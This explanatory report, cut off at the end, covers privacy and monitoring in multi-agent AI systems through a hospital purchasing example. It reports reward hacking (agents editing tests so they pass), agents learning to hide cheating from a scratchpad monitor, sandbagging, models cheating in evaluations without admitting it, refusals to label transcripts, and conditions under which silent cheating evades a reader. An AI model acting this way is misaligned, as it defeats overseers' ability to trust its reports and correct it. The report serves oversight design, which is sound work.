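Private information may still need protection when only the hospital's own agents read it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) argues that privacy requires both keeping outsiders away from data and data minimisation, which limits sharing even among trusted insiders, because attackers and infrastructure providers may be able to reach whatever the agents store. *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy test for systems with several users, also counts a violation when data merely enters the wrong agent's context.

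### Personal data in scratchpads

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep personal data out of their scratchpads when told to. Each model received an invented user profile with 26 items, such as age and health conditions, and had to decide whether to share one of them in a situation such as booking a restaurant table. The instructions told it to reason with placeholders instead of the real values. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its scratchpads, and the other seven reasoning models did so in about 1% or fewer. Real data appeared in 19% to 78% of scratchpads, depending on the model.

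Most of these leaks were very simple. For example, a model deciding whether to share someone's age began by writing down the age. The patient-use subordinate would probably also write down a patient's allergy before deciding whether to share it.

Newer models vary more in how often their reasoning exposes private information. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four families of open-weight models on protected records about other people. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked anything in its answers, but its reasoning exposed records in about half of its replies, compared with 3% for the larger Gemma 4 model. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference to how often it appeared only there.

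Longer reasoning makes the problem worse. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models' answers revealed less private data, but the share of scratchpads containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points. A hospital that chooses a model with long scratchpads because they are easier to monitor will therefore also collect more patient data.

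### What agents pass to one another

Messages between agents also contain more than the final answers. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. The typical task came with 29 private facts but needed only three. They had a coordinating agent and a worker carry out the tasks on five models from 2024, and counted a leak whenever an unneeded fact appeared.

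Final outputs leaked private information in 27% of nearly 5,000 runs, shared memory in 47% and messages between agents in 69%. In healthcare, the messages leaked it in 87% of runs. In one medical workflow the researchers audited, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but its message to another agent had included the patient's complete medical record.

The leak rates depend heavily on the test. Messages leaked private information in 28% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96% with Mistral Large, while the rates were 28% to 35% in a smaller test of four agent frameworks. The definition of a leak was also strict. But messages leaked more often than final outputs did with every model and in every field of work.

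A larger team spreads the same data to more agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) ran 485 of these tasks with different teams, all using Qwen3-32B. The share of tasks with at least one leak stayed at 61% to 63%. Agents outside the original pair received protected data in 34% to 39% of tasks when the team had one coordinator and six workers, and in 50% to 52% when it had two layers of coordinators. Agents also disclosed protected data in 26% of turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with less than 3% of other turns. The follow-up questions that help a supervisor catch misconduct could therefore also draw out patient data.

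Full read access brings all this data together in the supervisor. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) distinguishes direct disclosure from cumulative disclosure, which also depends on the recipient's earlier messages, and transitive disclosure, in which the recipient passes the data on. In the hospital, the patient-use record might contain a bed number and an unusual catheter, while the e-mail record contains a supplier's letter about a custom catheter for a named patient. Because the supervisor reads both records, it can connect the name to the bed, which neither subordinate can do.

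It isn't clear how often combining records reveals a protected fact that no single record contains. Ogundoyin and Ikram combined what pairs of agents had seen in about 173,000 cases and found none that revealed a protected fact neither agent already had. They also cite work by Patil and colleagues in which harmless answers from several agents together revealed such facts. A supervisor with four complete records has more to combine than either agent in a pair, but the danger of plain copying is better documented.

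### Redaction before reading

The hospital could remove patients' identities before the supervisor or a separate reader opens a record. Whether this harms detection depends on how the hospital removes them. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that processed invented customers' data and sometimes made errors, such as returning another customer's rows. One program read each log and tried to repair the fault, and another tried to identify the customer from the same log.

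| What the log contained | Faulty runs with a correct result after any repair (of 210) | Runs in which the customer could be singled out (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 210 | 65 |
| Text with e-mail addresses and similar patterns removed | 140 | 225 |
| Text with the identity fields removed | 140 | 221 |
| Results of comparisons, such as "no row belongs to this customer" | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms, consistent within each run | 210 | 0 |

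The two ordinary kinds of redaction hid whether the rows belonged to the right customer, so the repair program found none of the 60 faults of that type. They still left traces of private information, such as an encoded e-mail address in a notification. The figure of 65 for the full log is misleadingly low because, although the customer's identity was visible in every run, other customers' details often appeared beside it and produced a tie.

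With pseudonyms, a reader could still notice that the patient-use subordinate had counted patient P17 twice, which would be impossible if every name had been replaced with "[removed]". Comparison results reveal even less, but they cover only the comparisons that somebody thought to run. A second repair program, written independently, succeeded on all 42 faults with pseudonyms and on 39 with comparison results. A reader looking for deception needs to notice things nobody expected, so pseudonyms are probably the better choice.

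Pseudonyms don't hide everything. If Ward 4 has only one patient with a latex allergy, calling that patient P17 won't conceal much from the ward's staff. In the experiment, someone who already knew how many rows each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version of the log they saw. Removing certain counts from the comparison version prevented this without making the repairs worse. The experiment used programming faults and rule-based repair programs, so it doesn't show how well a language model would find deception in pseudonymised text.

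Any redactor first has to find the private data. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, 82% of detected leaks were paraphrases, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code, and searching for known patterns missed them. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that also checks who is about to receive the data. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 97% to 29% and preserved 94% of the permitted disclosures. Removing everything the filter detected cut unauthorised disclosure about as much, but preserved only 21% of the permitted disclosures. Nearly all the leaks that remained with the filter were ones it had failed to detect.

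The hospital should redact a copy of the scratchpad and leave the original unchanged. When Green and colleagues replaced private data in the reasoning before the model answered, the model's score for sharing appropriate information fell by about 8 percentage points on average. For some kinds of oversight, a redacted copy works almost as well as the original. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) found that removing personal data barely affected a method for tracing which agent had written which text.

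### Opening records only on suspicion

Hospitals often let staff open a restricted patient file in an emergency if they give a reason, and the hospital logs the access. The purchasing department could treat scratchpads the same way. A reader would first check the actions, with pseudonyms replacing real names in the tool results, and the software would release the scratchpad only if the reader found something suspicious.

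This protects many harmless records but misses more misconduct. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 jobs involve misconduct, and its reader does as well as GPT-4o did on the coding tricks Baker and colleagues studied, catching 60 from the actions alone or 95 with the scratchpads. If the check of actions alone also wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs, the hospital would open 105 scratchpads instead of 1,000, but it would miss at least 40 cases of misconduct instead of 5.

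It could also open a random 5% of the unflagged records. Those 45 or so extra scratchpads would include only about two of the 40 missed cases, but over many jobs these samples would give a rough estimate of how many cases the first check misses.

The software has to enforce the rule, because agents may hand over protected data to any colleague that asks. *EAIR* (2026) put agents from ten models in charge of protected personnel, financial and security data, told them to trust their colleagues and gave them a way to ask whether a request was authorised. In 90 runs, no agent asked who the requester was or what it was allowed to receive. The set-up made failure likely, but a supervisor's subordinates work under similar conditions. The access log should therefore record the reason for each access and the entries released, and the supervisor shouldn't be able to approve its own requests.

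### A verdict without the text

A separate reader can open the whole record and send the supervisor only the verdict. This keeps the patient data from the supervisor without redacting the record, which can make problems harder to detect. The reader still receives the patient data, which is another reason to give the reader a fresh context for each record.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reader to check outgoing messages. The reader compares a proposed message with the protected records and answers only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could reveal what the records contain.

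Even short answers can reveal private information. In one of Shim and colleagues' attacks, someone gave an agent a page of true and false statements about a person and asked it to delete the false ones. The agent wrote nothing private, but it left only the true statements on the page. A supervisor that could ask the reader any yes-or-no question could extract private information in a similar way, since 20 answers are enough to single out one person among a million. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which questions the supervisor can ask the reader.

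The supervisor also can't correct the reader's mistakes if the reader only answers "yes". If the reader named the broken rule, the supervisor would usually know enough to respond without receiving any information about a patient.

### Keeping records for less time

Deleting scratchpads early limits how much a thief or a careless employee can see. If the agents complete 20 jobs a day, the hospital holds scratchpads from 600 jobs under a 30-day limit and from about 3,600 under a six-month limit. But if the scratchpads from March have been deleted, someone reviewing the records in June can't discover that the subordinate handling prices invented a discount that month.

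The hospital could delete most scratchpads after 30 days and keep the action log, the verdicts and the records of flagged jobs for longer. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes (fingerprints that depend on a secret key) and keeping the full text in a separate, restricted store. Without the key, anyone could hash every possible patient number and look for a match. If the log contains only the text's fingerprint, the hospital can delete the text without breaking the hash chain that reveals tampering.

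Memory is harder, because a patient's details may survive in notes based on a deleted record. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that persistent memory creates an obligation to remove data, which agents have so far not recognised. Shah and Kathrotia want to keep the source of every surviving note, which conflicts with this obligation. The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by saving only totals in memory, such as "Ward 4 uses 40 boxes a month".

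### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it over to everything an agent produces from that data. The label can list who may receive the data. If a text draws on several sources, its permitted recipients are those that every source allows:

*R*(new text) = *R*(source 1) ∩ *R*(source 2) ∩ … ∩ *R*(source *k*)

Here *R* is a set of permitted recipients and ∩ means the members the sets share. If every agent may see the glove catalogue but only the patient-use subordinate and the separate reader may see the ward list, only those two may see a text based on both. Shim and colleagues apply the same principle to summaries, which a recipient may see only with permission for each record they draw on.

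One label would pass through the hospital's system as follows:

1. The patient-use subordinate requests Ward 4's list. The software that connects it to the ward records adds the label "patient data: patient-use subordinate and separate reader only". In *DelegateGuard* (2026), too, such connectors set the labels, and agents can't remove them by declaring the data harmless.
2. The subordinate reads the list, so everything it writes afterwards gets the same label, including its scratchpad, its notes and its draft answer, "40 boxes of latex-free gloves, one for the patient in bed 6".
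3. The harness blocks the answer, because the label doesn't permit the supervisor to receive it.
4. The subordinate puts the product and quantity on a form instead. Software checks that the form contains nothing else and that the total covers at least ten patients, then changes the label to "stock figure: purchasing agents". This authorised release is called declassification.
5. The supervisor receives "Ward 4, latex-free gloves, 40 boxes" and passes it to the ordering subordinate, which places the order.
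6. The separate reader opens the full record and sends the supervisor a verdict in a fixed format, which gets a new label after a similar check.

The minimum of ten patients is there because a small total can identify someone, as the row counts did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The hospital has to choose this minimum and write the other rules itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the two main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other don't pass on the limits of a person's consent.

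If the supervisor opens the subordinate's full record with special permission, the harness labels the supervisor's own context as patient data. It then blocks the supervisor's next instruction to the ordering subordinate, even if that instruction is only about delivery times. Researchers call this build-up of restrictions label creep. The labelling is this crude because, according to *Kairos* (2026), nobody can yet reliably track individual values through a language model. Simulations in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of agents and the distribution of tools among them substantially affect how labels spread.

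Full read access and strict labels therefore work poorly together if the supervisor does the reading. More precise tracking could help. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call. In a test with a small Qwen3-8B agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. A separate reader is a simpler solution because it gives no instructions that the labels could block.

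Labels can work well for controlling what leaves the system. Shim and colleagues' design, FlowSeal, checks every outgoing message using software the agent can't influence. It kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks, and the agent completed 72% of harmless tasks, compared with 76% under the best alternative. These tests involved one agent dealing with outsiders, not a supervisor reading its subordinates' records.

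### What European law requires

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and covers any patient data that the agents handle. Article 5 limits personal data, and how long an organisation may keep it in identifiable form, to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Article 9 gives health data extra protection, and Article 25 requires organisations to build data minimisation into their systems. A hospital that gave its supervisor every ward list would struggle to show that this was necessary if pseudonyms were enough. Pseudonymised data is still personal data for a hospital that holds the key, so the same limits apply to it.

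The EU's AI Act requires some logging but leaves room to limit what the supervisor collects. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require their providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These articles do not specifically require logs of scratchpads, and the six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

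The duties also apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list includes software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, but not software that orders gloves, so the hospital's purchasing agents are very unlikely to be covered. The duties were originally due to apply to emergency triage systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so a hospital that uses such a system should check which timetable is in force. The GDPR applies either way, and it also requires the hospital to keep patient data secure and to be able to show that it follows the rules, which is difficult without any logs.

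### Logs that nobody reads

Recording everything and letting nobody read it is a poor way for a hospital to protect privacy, because the sensitive data can still be stolen and misconduct that could harm patients goes unnoticed. For example, if the subordinate that orders supplies starts adding bed numbers and allergies to its delivery notes, a supervisor that compares the notes with the ward data can stop it.

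El Yagoubi and colleagues' results support this reply. In 62% of their healthcare runs, the agents' messages or memory contained data that the task didn't need, but the final output didn't. Nobody could have found these violations without looking at the agents' internal text, and patients can't be expected to notice them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) observes that people may know only the supervisor they deal with, and that companies and regulators need to see which agent acted and for whom.

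Staff can still open unread logs after a complaint, but by then the supplier may have had the patient's details for months. This is a good reason to have something read the records promptly, though not necessarily the supervisor. A separate reader can find the allergy in the delivery notes without giving the supervisor the ward list.

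## Measuring whether the reader works, and what it costs

A separate reader helps only if it notices misconduct without flagging so many honest jobs that staff start ignoring its warnings. The hospital can measure the reader's detection and false-alarm rates before relying on it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) proposes using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs.

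### Rare misconduct and false alarms

The detection rate (the share of bad runs flagged) and the false alarm rate don't show how many of a reader's flags are correct. That share, called precision, also depends on how common misconduct is. If *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *db* / [*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose the agents of a large hospital group complete 10,000 runs a day, and 10 of these are bad. A reader with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches 9 of the 10, but also flags about 100 harmless runs. Staff receive about 109 flags, of which 8% are correct. If each flag takes 15 minutes to check, staff spend about 27 hours a day checking them. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they receive about 19 flags, nearly half of them correct, and spend under five hours.

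Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only one more case a day, so when misconduct is this rare, a low false alarm rate usually matters more. Overall accuracy is useless here, because a reader that never flags anything classifies 99.9% of runs correctly.

It takes many harmless runs to show that a false alarm rate is low. If a reader raises no false alarms in *n* harmless runs, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Shah and Kathrotia's full record produced no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 2.5%, or 250 false alarms a day in the hospital group. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless runs, and someone would have to confirm that they were harmless.

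### The same cases with and without the scratchpad

To find out whether full read access improves detection, the hospital should run the same reader on the same cases with and without the scratchpads. It should also set both versions to the same false alarm rate, because a reader that flags more runs overall will also catch more bad ones. Guan and colleagues found that scratchpads helped on average, but they could still have made detection worse in some cases.

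Suppose the hospital plants 200 faults. The reader catches 110 of them with or without the scratchpad, 40 only with it and 15 only without it. The scratchpad raises the detection rate from 62.5% to 75%, but it also makes the reader miss those 15 faults, perhaps because the reader accepted an excuse. If the hospital investigated everything flagged in either condition, it would catch 165 faults (82.5%), with more false alarms.

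Readers can do worse when they see more of the record, and this happens often enough to test for. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that in three simulated sabotage settings, readers with less of the record often did better than readers with all of it.

Other parts of the record can be as important as the scratchpad. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to explain 220 failed jobs. With the complete traces, including the instructions and messages each agent had received, a model named the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only what the agents had received cut accuracy on the exact step from 30% to 19%, which suggests that the hospital would find it harder to locate the step where a job failed if its provider encrypted the supervisor's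 assignments.

### Tests that are too easy

In these tests the model was also given the correct result of each job. Without it, the share of exact steps fell from 30% to 26%. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined how knowing the correct answer affects a reader. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without planting any errors. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions, and in another 24 it was right but the reasoning contained an error.

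Eight models then read the solutions and judged whether each contained an error. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions they passed, was 0.637, where guessing scores 0.5. It rose to 0.796 when the researchers supplied the correct answer. Detection improved by about 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers, but showed no sign of improving for faulty reasoning that led to a right answer. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of these solutions that the readers flagged fell by 66 percentage points. The readers were therefore often judging a solution by its answer when they seemed to be checking its reasoning.

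The hospital's test could go wrong in the same way. If Supplier B really is the cheapest, a reader that knows this may approve a comparison in which the subordinate opened only two of the six price lists. The test should include correct results reached by luck, like this one, and should give the reader the right answer only if the reader will also have it in daily use.

Readers do much better on some other material. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the detection rate for errors in policy research papers rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months, measured on papers with a single error. Detection rates depend on how hard the test cases are, so the hospital needs cases that resemble its own work.

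The quickest way to get test cases for the reader is to plant faults in real records. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, does this with recordings of coding agents, using a library of more than 40 kinds of failure. Whoever plants a fault knows where it is, so nobody has to search for it, but planting it can leave accidental clues.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such clues in *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. In one part, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these runs found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

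In another collection, a simple program that looked only at the words of the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50%. But on failures that arose naturally, the program found 20% and GPT-4.1 found 55%. The hospital should therefore include real faults that staff have found, and calculate their detection rate separately.

### Finding the agent and the step

A flag saves staff more time if it shows them where to look. Researchers call this failure attribution, and usually test it by giving a model the log of a failed job and asking which agent and step caused the failure. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed jobs with an average of 22 steps, and the best early method found the correct step 14.2% of the time.

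*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports much better results with a method that checks how agents use the information they receive. A model first estimates which earlier events each event in the log relied on. It then examines at most two of these links and judges whether the receiving agent used the information properly, introduced an error, passed on an old one or repaired it. Finally, it reads the whole log together with these findings and picks a step as the source of the error. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer back to the program would not have shown whether the program or the agent made the mistake.

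The method identified the right agent in 67% of cases and the right step in 58%, averaged over five sets of logs. On three of the sets, it did at least as well as a version that checked every link, but checked only 13% to 23% as many links. However, about 85% of the 1,228 runs came from *Who&When Pro*, whose planted errors can contain clues. On the two sets of natural failures, the method found the right step in 31% and 54% of cases. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the right step in roughly 45% to 50% of cases.

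Long logs are harder. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the right step in 7.6% of them when it read each log at once, and in 24.1% when it first summarised segments of the log and then reread the original text of suspicious steps. With the second method, it named the responsible role in 51%, but always blaming the most frequently responsible role in each of the five sources would have scored 40%.

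| Test | Failed jobs | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 1,228, mostly with planted errors | 67% | 58% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete traces | 220, natural | 66% | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues, staged reading | 1,140, natural and long | 51% | 24% |

People also struggle to agree on which step caused a failure. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. For example, the price subordinate might leave out Supplier D, and the supervisor, which is supposed to count the suppliers, might not do so. Who&When defines the cause as the earliest error whose correction would have saved the job, which here is the subordinate's omission. Chen and colleagues define it as the point at which failure became inevitable, which here is the supervisor's missed count.

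Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such judgements in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by restarting coding agents from different points in failed runs and measuring how often they then succeeded. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that AI judges had blamed. The newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. A reader that must name a mistake will usually name one, so the hospital should let it answer that there was no mistake, and should treat any step it names as a place to start looking rather than as proof against a subordinate.

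All of these benchmarks start from a job that has visibly failed. If the gloves arrive on time but cost slightly more, nobody may notice that anything went wrong, so the hospital would still need a reader to detect the problem in the first place.

### Auditors of real transcripts

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, as readers on that earlier task. The models audited transcripts of AI agents in which METR's human reviewers had labelled misconduct. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides how capable it is. Most of the sandbagging agents had been instructed to sabotage the task, and the researchers who built the collection then edited that instruction out of the agents' reasoning, so these cases may not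 resemble an agent's own attempts to deceive.

In the hospital group's 10,000 daily runs, a false alarm rate of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms for every 8 catches. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not good enough where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate has to allow for the reader's errors. If the reader flags a share *q* of all runs, the estimated share of bad runs is

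*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If a reader catches 80% of bad runs, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8.75% of all runs, then about 5% of runs are bad. But this estimate is unreliable when misconduct is rare. If 0.1% of runs are bad, the same reader flags 5.075% of all runs. A hospital that believed the false alarm rate was 4.9% would then estimate that 0.23% of runs were bad, more than twice the true figure. If it believed the rate was 5.1%, its estimate would be below zero.

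Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have got them to do it, but kept METR's prompt so the results would be comparable. In the hospital's tests, a refusal should count as a missed case unless the software passes the record to another reader.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed an automated reader to find cheating in its tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how staff revised the reader several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. The reader found attempted cheating by every model in the analysis. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds, and people still review transcripts before it publishes capability results.

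The hospital could do the same on a smaller scale. If staff find 40 bad runs by hand and the reader flags 32 of them, its estimated detection rate is 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from 65% to 90%. The estimate is also too high if the reader tends to miss the same runs that staff overlooked, since those are not among the 40. Revising the reader until it does well on a fixed set of cases inflates its score too, so the hospital should set some cases aside for a final test.

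Asking subordinates whether they misbehaved would not replace the manual search, because models in AISI's tests did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Reading everything, samples or summaries

In the hospital, a reader that opens everything reads 800,000 tokens per job. Suppose a strong reader costs $5 per million tokens and a cheap one costs $0.50. The strong reader catches 90% of the bad jobs it opens. The cheap reader flags 10% of all jobs, including 95% of the bad ones. It can also summarize each job's record in 8,000 tokens, and the summary keeps the detail that reveals a bad job 60% of the time. These figures are invented to compare the options for 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are bad.

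| Plan | Cost of reading | Bad jobs caught |
|---|---|---|
| The strong reader opens everything | $4,000 | 9 |
| The strong reader opens a random 5% | $200 | 0.45 on average |
| The strong reader opens only summaries | $440, plus the cost of writing them | 5.4 on average |
| The cheap reader opens everything and passes on what it flags | $800 | 8.6 on average |

Staged reading looks best here because it catches nearly as many bad jobs as the strong reader alone, at a fifth of the cost. But its catch rate depends on the cheap reader. If excuses led that reader to pass half of the bad jobs, staged reading would catch only 4.5 of them.

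A random sample is a poor way to catch a single bad order but a good way to find a habit. If the hospital opens a share *s* of its records, the chance of catching at least one of *n* bad jobs is

1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ

With a 5% sample and a 90% detection rate, the chance of catching the subordinate is 4.5% after one bad job and 90% after fifty. At 20 jobs a day, a subordinate that always skipped Supplier D would probably be caught within three days. If it skipped Supplier D in one job out of a hundred, fifty bad jobs would take 250 days. Another advantage of sampling is that excuses can't affect which records are chosen.

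Reading selectively can improve accuracy as well as save money. Zhang and colleagues' staged method used summaries to decide where to look, then the original text to determine what had happened. It found about three times as many root causes as reading everything at once. Using summaries this way is better than judging from the summary alone.

Costs vary widely with the length of the logs and the difficulty of the question. Guo and colleagues spent about $1.90 on model use for all 1,228 runs, nearly all of which fit into a 32,000-token context, whereas METR spent roughly $400,000 on its Hugging Face investigation.

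If the supervisor does the reading, the text adds to the cost of every later step because it stays in the supervisor's context. Taking 50 more steps with 800,000 extra tokens in context means processing 40 million more tokens, though providers often charge less for repeated text. A separate reader avoids this because it can discard a record after giving its verdict. After status checks filled his supervisor's context with transcripts, Garg told it not to fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question. For the hospital, a suitable rule would let the supervisor request particular log entries but never a whole record.

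### What people still have to check

According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies that monitor their own agents use models to flag suspicious transcripts and people to judge the flags and decide how to respond. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on people remaining able to judge the flags.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent systems weaken this ability. Agents produce more text than people can follow, and people who approve one request after another stop paying attention ("approval fatigue"). People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Over time, they lose the skills they need to notice a mistake, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Much of the evidence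 comes from other kinds of automation and from studies of AI writing and coding, so it doesn't show how quickly this would happen to people who check a reader's flags.

In the hospital group, though, only 9 of the 109 flags a day would be real cases. Staff would correctly dismiss about eleven of every twelve flags, and could soon start dismissing the real cases too. Garg dropped a plan to approve every new subordinate because he expected to start approving them without really reviewing them.

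Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction at important points, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their skills. The purchasing department could hide the reader's verdict until a staff member has looked at the relevant log entries and recorded an opinion. It could also plant a few faults in the queue to check whether staff still notice them. Buyers could do one price comparison a week by hand, to stay familiar with the suppliers and to produce a correct result to test the agents against.

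People also need to check the reader itself. The table groups these checks into coverage (whether the reader sees the runs), capability (whether it can recognise misconduct) and trust (whether the hospital can rely on its verdicts).

| Claim about the reader | How staff can check it |
|---|---|
| Coverage: every run gets a verdict | Compare the number of runs the harness started with the number of verdicts, and count refusals, crashes and records with unreadable parts |
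| Capability: it catches enough misconduct with few enough false alarms | Test it on planted faults, faults that staff have found and honest jobs, and repeat the test whenever a model or prompt changes |
| Trust: its verdicts are honest and reach staff unaltered | Read a random sample of the runs it passed, and compare its verdicts with those of a different model |

The checks depend on one another. A reader that detects 90% of the bad runs it judges, but judges only 80% of all bad runs, catches 72% of them. Comparing two models shows little if both tend to make the same mistakes, so the sample that people read is the most important check on whether the reader can be trusted. The sample can be small, but someone has to read the original records rather than the reader's account of them.

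People also have to decide what counts as misconduct. Some of the models that AISI questioned acknowledged what they had done but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. For example, the purchasing department has to decide whether a subordinate may skip a supplier because registration is tedious. Until it does, nobody can say whether a flag for skipping one is correct or a false alarm.

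## Acting on findings without teaching agents to hide

Suppose the purchasing department decides that no subordinate may skip a supplier, and the reader then flags the price subordinate for leaving out Supplier D. The hospital will want to stop the order and prevent a repeat. Some ways of doing this also reward agents for not writing down their plans, which makes later scratchpads less useful.

### OpenAI's penalty experiment

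The best-known evidence comes from the March 2025 paper in which Baker and colleagues also showed how well scratchpad reading could work. They trained a less advanced agent on coding tasks, rewarding it for making a set of failing tests pass. They told the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. To check for cheating, they undid the agent's changes to the tests and ran them again. If the program had passed before and now failed, the agent had cheated.

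The agent soon learned to edit the tests and wrote openly about doing so. GPT-4o, reading only the scratchpad, caught nearly all the cheating runs from about halfway through training. The researchers then trained another agent the same way, except that it earned the reward only if its program passed the tests and GPT-4o did not flag its scratchpad.

This second agent produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o caught almost none of it. In one run, the agent wrote in its scratchpad about which files to look at and what to double-check, then edited a test so that it would always pass. A developer who saw only GPT-4o's reports would have thought the penalty had worked, because flags disappear whether an agent stops cheating or only stops writing about it.

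Baker and colleagues also tried using the reader without a penalty. They let each agent retry a task up to 32 times, until GPT-4o accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalised agent did better. From about a quarter of the way through, a growing share of its accepted solutions were cheats, while the unpenalised agent's share stayed at the same low level. But by the middle of training, the unpenalised agent often used all 32 attempts without producing a solution GPT-4o accepted.

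The experiment shows that a penalty can teach an agent to hide its intentions, but not how quickly this would happen with other tasks, readers or models. GPT-4o had no access to the agents' actions, and a reader with access could have detected the edited tests. The cheat was also easy enough to carry out without written reasoning, which might not be true of a long fraud.

### How approval changes what a subordinate writes

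The same thing could happen to a supervisor that reads scratchpads, if its approval determines a subordinate's reward:

1. The price subordinate writes that it will skip Supplier D, and does so. The supervisor reads this and rejects the work.
2. In another run, the subordinate skips Supplier D without writing about it. The supervisor notices nothing and approves.
3. Training makes the approved run more likely. Both runs contain the same misconduct, so what the subordinate learns from the comparison is to leave out the sentence.
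4. After many rounds, the scratchpad contains whatever the supervisor tends to approve. It has become a message to the supervisor, much like the final answer, and is no better as evidence.

Whether silence pays depends on the other evidence. Let *h* be the chance that honest work earns the reward, *c* the chance that a cheat would earn it if nobody were looking for misconduct, and *d* the share of silent cheats that the reader still catches from the actions. Silent cheating pays better than honest work if

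*c*(1 − *d*) > *h*

If a cheat always looks like finished work and the reader catches 60% of silent cheats, silent cheating succeeds 40% of the time. An agent that can do the job honestly 80% of the time has no reason to switch to silent cheating, but one that succeeds only 30% of the time does. In OpenAI's experiment, the reader could not see actions, so it could catch almost no silent cheats. Penalties are therefore most dangerous on hard jobs and with readers that depend heavily on the scratchpad.

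Rejecting one glove order doesn't retrain a commercial model. The steps above apply if the hospital trains its own open-weight model or a developer trains its models on supervisors' verdicts. Weaker versions could occur without training. The subordinate might save a note that its work was rejected after it mentioned the registration. Staff might rewrite its instructions until the flags stop, or the supervisor might send more jobs to whichever subordinate has the cleanest scratchpads. Baker and colleagues did not test these cases, but each one selects for how the record looks.

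### Pressure that nobody intends

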